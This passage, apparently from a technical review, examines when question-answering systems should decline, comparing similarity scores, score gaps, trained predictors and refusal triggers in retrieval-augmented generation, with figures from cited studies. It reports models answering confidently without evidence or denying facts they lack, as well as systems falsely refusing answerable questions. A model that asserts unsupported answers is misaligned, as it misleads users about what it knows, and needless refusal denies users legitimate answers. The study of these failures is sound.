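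The two signals are probably related, because a model that recognises a name tends to retrieve more about it, which should raise its confidence in the answer. Researchers could test whether recognition also affects abstention in another way by adding the activity of these latents to a regression that already includes confidence, as Kumaran and colleagues did with embeddings. None of these studies did so. Recognition is one possible reason that Gemma's hidden states still predicted abstention after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for both kinds of confidence.

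### What an outside embedding could miss

An embedding computed outside the model could easily miss a recognition signal inside it. "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men" differ by one number, so an embedding model would probably place them close together. A Wikipedia search for "20 Angry Men", the invented film, would probably return the article about the real one, which could produce a high RAG score. Yet the two titles activated opposite latents in Gemma.

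An outside embedding is also the same for every model, but hidden states can reflect that one model has learned a lot about a minor footballer while another has learned nothing.

Summarising the embeddings discards more information, and the ten components that Kumaran and colleagues used may not capture whether a name is familiar. The weak results for embeddings in GPT-4o therefore don't rule out that the model declined because it didn't recognise a name.

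An outside embedding might still do well on some of these tests, especially if invented names look invented. Researchers could check by training the Pythia study's probe on outside embeddings of the same names. If this new probe did nearly as well as the original, much of what the original detected would be visible in the names themselves.

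## Should a system decline when similarity or retrieval scores are low?

A similarity or retrieval score could be useful even if models don't rely on anything like it when they decline. A developer can calculate the score outside the model and make the system decline whenever it is too low, whatever the model would have answered.

Declining when scores are low can work for a narrow model that receives the wrong kind of text, and for a system that has to answer from a set of documents. It is a poor way to judge what a general chatbot knows. Even in document search, the simplest rule, which declines when the highest similarity score falls below a threshold, is often little better than chance.

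### How a threshold trades errors for refusals

Selective answering means answering some questions and declining the rest. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the score threshold for answering lowers coverage, but it lowers the error rate only if the model is wrong more often on the newly declined questions than on the ones it still answers.

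The scores and results below are invented.

| Question | Similarity score | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dante's birthplace | 0.92 | Right |
| Obama's birthplace | 0.88 | Right |
| Obama's kindergarten | 0.84 | Wrong |
| Director of *12 Angry Men* | 0.81 | Right |
| Director of the invented film *20 Angry Men* | 0.77 | Wrong |
| Capital of Peru | 0.71 | Right |
| Heating value of coal coke | 0.62 | Wrong |
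| An obscure footballer's club | 0.48 | Right |
| Length of an obscure song | 0.41 | Wrong |
| An obscure poet's birthplace | 0.33 | Wrong |

The next table shows what happens if the system declines every question below a threshold. A right answer earns 1 point and declining earns none.

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if it costs 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
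| None | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 0 | -10 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 70% | 43% | 1 | -5 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 2 | 60% | 33% | 2 | -2 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the best thresholds are 0.70 and 0.80. If it loses 3, the best is 0.90, even though that discards four of the five right answers. Any threshold high enough to block the wrong answer about Obama's kindergarten also discards at least three right ones. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.76 in this example, and it is usually lower for real similarity scores.

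### Distance works best for a narrow model

In 2022, Ren and colleagues used their out-of-distribution scores to decide which summaries and translations to withhold. Their summarization model was trained on BBC articles, and people used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate its summaries of BBC articles, CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, Reddit stories and chat dialogues.

The table shows how well three signals ranked the summaries by quality. The figures are Kendall correlations, which compare rankings much as Spearman correlations do.

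| Signal | BBC articles only | All four sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Distance of the summary's embedding from the training examples | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The researchers combined the two signals by adding each summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance. A summary with higher perplexity than 60% of the others and a greater distance than 90% of them would score 150. The system would withhold the summaries with the highest totals first.

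Distance from the training data barely predicted which summaries of BBC articles were good. It was more useful when the summaries came from mixed sources, mainly because it differed between sources. As the system withheld more summaries, it withheld those of Reddit stories and dialogues first and those of BBC articles last. Perplexity was less reliable on unfamiliar text, with a correlation with summary quality of only 0.068 on the dialogues, which is why combining it with distance worked well.

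For translation, the combination also beat perplexity alone when the sources were mixed, by 0.361 to 0.286. But distance alone did worse than perplexity unless the system withheld more than about 65% of the translations.

Declining when text is far from the training data suits a summariser trained on one publisher's articles, because its developers have the training examples and its worst failures come on visibly different text. For some CNN articles, for example, the whole summary was "All images are copyrighted". A general chatbot has trained on news, dialogues, Reddit posts and much else, so its factual errors are more like the summariser's bad summaries of BBC articles, which distance could hardly detect.

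### Two uses of retrieval

The RAG score in the SimpleQA experiment came from a Wikipedia search whose results GPT-4o never saw. The score had almost no correlation with how hard the questions were for GPT-4o, so it would be a poor way to decide when a model that answers from memory should decline.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the model does receive the search results. There is a better reason to decline when the search fails, because the model then lacks the text it was supposed to use. But the failure is hard to detect, because a search tool normally returns its closest passages even if none of them contains the answer.

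### Passages that are related but don't contain the answer

How often a model declines when a passage lacks the answer can depend on how relevant the passage looks. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained T5 to answer questions from a passage, and to output "unanswerable" when the passage was picked at random. The trained model declined 98.0% of the time on new random passages, but only 1.1% of the time on passages that discussed the question without answering it. For a question about who plays King Joffrey, one such passage praised the actor's performance but didn't name him.

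T5 had apparently learned to check only whether the passage was on topic. The researchers then added training questions that people had written to seem answerable from a passage, and abstention on the related passages rose to 99.9%. So the failure came from training examples that were too easy. The exact figures don't carry over to chatbots, because ChatGPT wrote the related test passages and T5 did only this one task.

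The same shortcut can make a trigger look better than it is. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, measured how often a signal ranks a question with sufficient evidence above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Counting how many of the question's words occur in the passage scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573 when people had written those questions about the passage.

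Telling a model to decline when it lacks the answer helps only partly. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" to questions whose answers were not in the documents. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of those questions. The most cautious model, Phi-4, also declined 18.3% of the questions whose answers were in the documents.

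Still, a model given related passages can be better at detecting that it lacks a fact than a model given none. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The models could search the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The benchmark has 700 questions that those pages answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented later. The table shows averages across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

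| Setting | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches if the model wants them | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One benchmark question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B answered that the context didn't contain the answer, while Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor wasn't a recognised item and would provide 0 points. The benchmark counts Qwen's answer as a failure, because a newer item can exist without appearing in old pages. The benefit of searching also holds under a more lenient rule that counts such denials as abstentions.

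Further searching made the models less likely to decline and barely improved their accuracy. GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about the Sulfur Cube after one search, then searched again and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Models also correctly declined less often when they were given ten passages instead of five, and when the query was rewritten and a second model reordered the results by relevance. Better retrieval may find passages that look more like answers, but the comparison of one search with several doesn't separate the effect of the extra text from the effect of the follow-up queries.

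For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned a passage that was the source of the question's familiar background. Such a passage could easily score well on similarity while containing nothing about the missing fact, so a similarity threshold could fail to flag the question as unanswerable.

### Detecting a failed search

The highest similarity score is a weak sign that a search has succeeded. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested it with 11 search methods on 28 datasets, counting a search as successful if any of the first 25 documents was relevant. On datasets that require logical reasoning, the score's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.61.

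They recommend looking at how the scores are spread. One simple measure is the score gap,

gap = *s*₁ - *s*₂₅

where *s*₁ is the highest score and *s*₂₅ the 25th highest. Suppose two searches both have a top score of 0.85. If the 25th score is 0.55 in one and 0.80 in the other, the gaps are 0.30 and 0.05. The first search has found something that stands out, and the second has found many documents that are about equally related to the question.

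For one search method on ordinary topical questions, using the gap raised the AUROC from 0.583 to 0.724. On the reasoning datasets, measures of spread reached an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.65 with the neural search methods.

Holdcroft and colleagues also checked whether the gap helps a model give correct answers. They had Qwen3.6-27B use the retrieved documents to answer 1,384 reasoning questions, then calculated what its accuracy would have been if it had answered only the questions with the best scores.

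| Share of questions answered | Accuracy when ranked by top similarity | Accuracy when ranked by score gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |

Declining half the questions therefore raises accuracy by 5 points at best, about as much as GPT-4o gained from its own abstentions in the SimpleQA experiment. By these figures, the model would have answered about 58% of the declined questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, the rule prevents 21 wrong answers but also 29 right ones, so it is worth using only if a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good.

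A trained predictor can do much better. In *Your Retriever Already Knows*, Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026) combined 24 features to predict whether a search had found a page that fully answers the question. Nineteen describe the search scores, such as how quickly they fall, and five describe the question's text, such as its length. They tested the predictor on page images from eight subject areas, including physics, finance and pharmaceuticals.

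| Predictor | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Highest similarity score | 0.593 |
| A language model that looks at the retrieved pages | 0.649 |
| The 24 features, trained on the same subject area | 0.856 |
| The 24 features, tested on a subject area left out of training | 0.706 |

The 0.856 is the best result here for using retrieval scores to decide when to decline, but it depends on more than 1,000 labelled training questions from each subject area. *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification* (Veselý, 2026), a longer account of the work, reports that a single predictor for all eight areas reached only 0.771. All these figures are for finding the right page, which a model can still misread.

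Some of the predictor's success may also come from surface cues. When the researchers selected a smaller set of features that transferred better to new subjects, the set included all five features of the question's text. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier given only the question could partly identify the unanswerable ones in three of their six datasets, with scores of 0.61 to 0.69. A trigger that learns such cues from a test set may fail on real users' questions.

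The Czech nuclear regulator wanted an assistant that could search its documents without sending them to an outside company. In a test on these documents, Veselý set each predictor's threshold so that it accepted 90% of the standard answerable questions. The 24-feature predictor then accepted 12% of the questions that the documents don't cover, compared with 28% for the language model. Combining the two reduced this to 6%. The highest similarity score was no better than chance at separating these questions from answerable ones (AUROC 0.49). The test included only 100 such questions, and GPT-4o wrote them, so performance on real questions could be quite different.

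A system can also read the passages without writing an answer. Chen and colleagues built RINSE, which checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages together as sufficient. It puts the three results on a common scale, corrects for the number of passages, and adds the results. RINSE ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model that judged the same evidence. It takes about 37 milliseconds per question.

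### What happens when the system refuses

Detecting a failed search is useful only if declining is better than what the model would otherwise do. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested this by removing the articles that answer each question from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They used 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, which typically requires facts from two articles.

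The table shows what five models did on the Natural Questions set when the search tool returned irrelevant passages as usual. The remaining replies were abstentions or contained no answer. The last column, which can be calculated from the other two, gives the points a system would gain per 100 questions by declining them all, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

| Model | Right from memory | Wrong | Gain from declining |
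| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% | 79% | 75 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6% | 70% | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 51% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 53% | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A failed search is an excellent reason for the small Qwen model to decline. But if Sonnet 5.5 declined whenever a search failed, it would lose as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones, even if the system detected failed searches perfectly. The automatic grading sometimes marks right answers as wrong, so declining may be even less worthwhile than the table suggests.

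The researchers then made the tool return a message that it had found no reliable results. Averaged over both question sets, abstention by the two Qwen models and Haiku rose from 24% to 84%, and their wrong answers fell from 65% to 11%. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory anyway, and their abstention rose only from 1% to 3%. Instructing a model in the system prompt to answer "unknown" when it had no supporting evidence worked better for these two, but their abstention still reached only 17%.

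Search-R1, a model trained with rewards for correct answers and none for "unknown", abstained less than 1% of the time. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. If an application must never answer without a source, the developer should therefore have the system decline instead of leaving the decision to the model.

Those results assume a tool that always detects when the answer is missing. Chandradevan and colleagues also tried realistic triggers, including a reranker that scores each passage against the question. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B on Natural Questions.

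| Trigger | Unanswerable questions with a refusal | Answerable questions with a refusal | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Statistics of the search scores | 16% | 5% | 26% |
| Reranker, strict limit on false refusals | 26% | 4% | 29% |
| Reranker, looser limit | 46% | 8% | 45% |
| Language model that reads the passages | 61% | 28% | 54% |
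| Perfect detector | 100% | 0% | 91% |

False refusals lower accuracy by varying amounts. The language model wrongly refused 28% of answerable questions, but this lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on answerable questions by only about 1 point, from 31.5% to 30.4%. If the refusals had been random and each had left a question unanswered, accuracy would have dropped by about 9 points. So most of them were probably on questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, or that it could still answer after another search. For Qwen3 32B on HotpotQA, a similar rate of false refusals lowered accuracy by 8 points.

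False refusals were also common in a study of Korean regional policy reports. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared several question-answering systems on 90 questions that the reports answer and 10 that they don't. In each of three runs, an ordinary retrieval system with a strict instruction to refuse declined all 10 unanswerable questions, but also 18 or 19 of the answerable ones. Nearly two thirds of its refusals were mistakes, partly because so few of the questions were unanswerable.

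In about half of these false refusals, the system had retrieved at least one passage that supported the answer. Khoeurn and colleagues attribute these refusals to the strict instruction. But the system had retrieved all the supporting passages in only one case per run. If a question asks for a comparison of two regions and the search finds figures for only one, declining is reasonable and the error is in the search.

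MARO, the more elaborate system, made the opposite mistake. It almost never declined an answerable question, but for most of the unanswerable ones its response noted that evidence was missing and then offered related information anyway. A variant with a checking step that could replace an answer with a refusal did better on balance than either system, declining 8 of the 10 unanswerable questions and between 6 and 8 of the 90 answerable ones.

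### What the search found and what the model knows

The results for Sonnet and Opus show that a retrieval score doesn't measure whether the model already knows the answer. Query-level uncertainty tries to fill this gap by estimating from the question, before the model writes anything, whether that particular model can answer. The estimate could come from the name-recognition signals inside Gemma and Claude, or from asking a model in advance how likely it is to be right.

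An estimate like this suits a model that answers from memory because it can differ between two models given the same question. It takes less computation than generating an answer and then checking it, but it misses any information that would emerge as the model worked out the answer.

But an estimate made from the question alone can't reflect what a search found. Chen and colleagues paired each question in three datasets with one set of passages that answered it and another that didn't. A classifier that saw only the question scored exactly 0.5, because its input was the same in both cases.

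Judging the finished answer may not solve the problem either. One of the three datasets consists of invented news, so a model can't know the answers in advance. There, four methods that examine the model's answer scored 0.50 to 0.52 at recognising sufficient evidence, while RINSE scored 0.77.

The two kinds of signal therefore complement each other.

| | The passages contain the answer | The passages don't contain it |
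| --- | --- | --- |
| **The model knows the answer** | Answer | Answer from memory, or decline if the answer needs a source |
| **The model doesn't know the answer** | Answer from the passages | Decline |

A system that declines whenever the retrieved passages are inadequate will refuse some questions the model could answer from its own knowledge. If it relies only on query-level uncertainty, it will refuse some questions the passages could answer. A system with good estimates of both could decline only when neither the passages nor the model can supply the answer.

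There is some evidence that combining signals helps. Distance improved on perplexity for mixed sources in the summarisation and translation tests, and n-gram counts sometimes improved on log-probabilities for factual questions. Veselý and colleagues added a language model's assessment of the retrieved pages to their 24 features. This raised the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.911 on the Czech documents when the system retrieved five pages, but the gain across the eight subject areas, from 0.856 to 0.863, could be due to chance. The assessment came from a second model, so the study doesn't test whether adding the answering model's own confidence would help.

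### Choosing a trigger

For a chatbot that answers from memory, the model's calibrated confidence or its query-level uncertainty is the better starting point. A Wikipedia search score or a question embedding is worth adding only if it improves decisions on the questions its users ask.

For a model with one narrow task, such as summarising a particular kind of document, an out-of-distribution score can catch inputs of the wrong kind. The system should use perplexity to decide whether to answer the rest, since distance from the training data is nearly useless among familiar inputs.

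When every answer needs a source, as at a nuclear regulator, the system should decline if the retrieved passages are insufficient, even if the model could answer correctly without them. The highest similarity score is a poor basis for deciding when to decline. The score gap is better and needs no training. If the developer has labelled questions about the same documents, a predictor trained on them is better still.

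Such a system can use more than one signal. Veselý suggests answering when the predicted chance of a successful search is high, and declining or passing the question to a person when it is low. When the chance is in between, a language model reads the retrieved pages before the system decides. The predictor takes about 2 milliseconds and the language model about 6 seconds, so it makes sense to use the language model only for doubtful cases.

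A search assistant built on a strong model should decline less often when retrieval scores are low, because the model is often right even when the search fails. If its confidence is high, the assistant could answer from memory and tell the user that it found no source. If its confidence is also low, it could decline.
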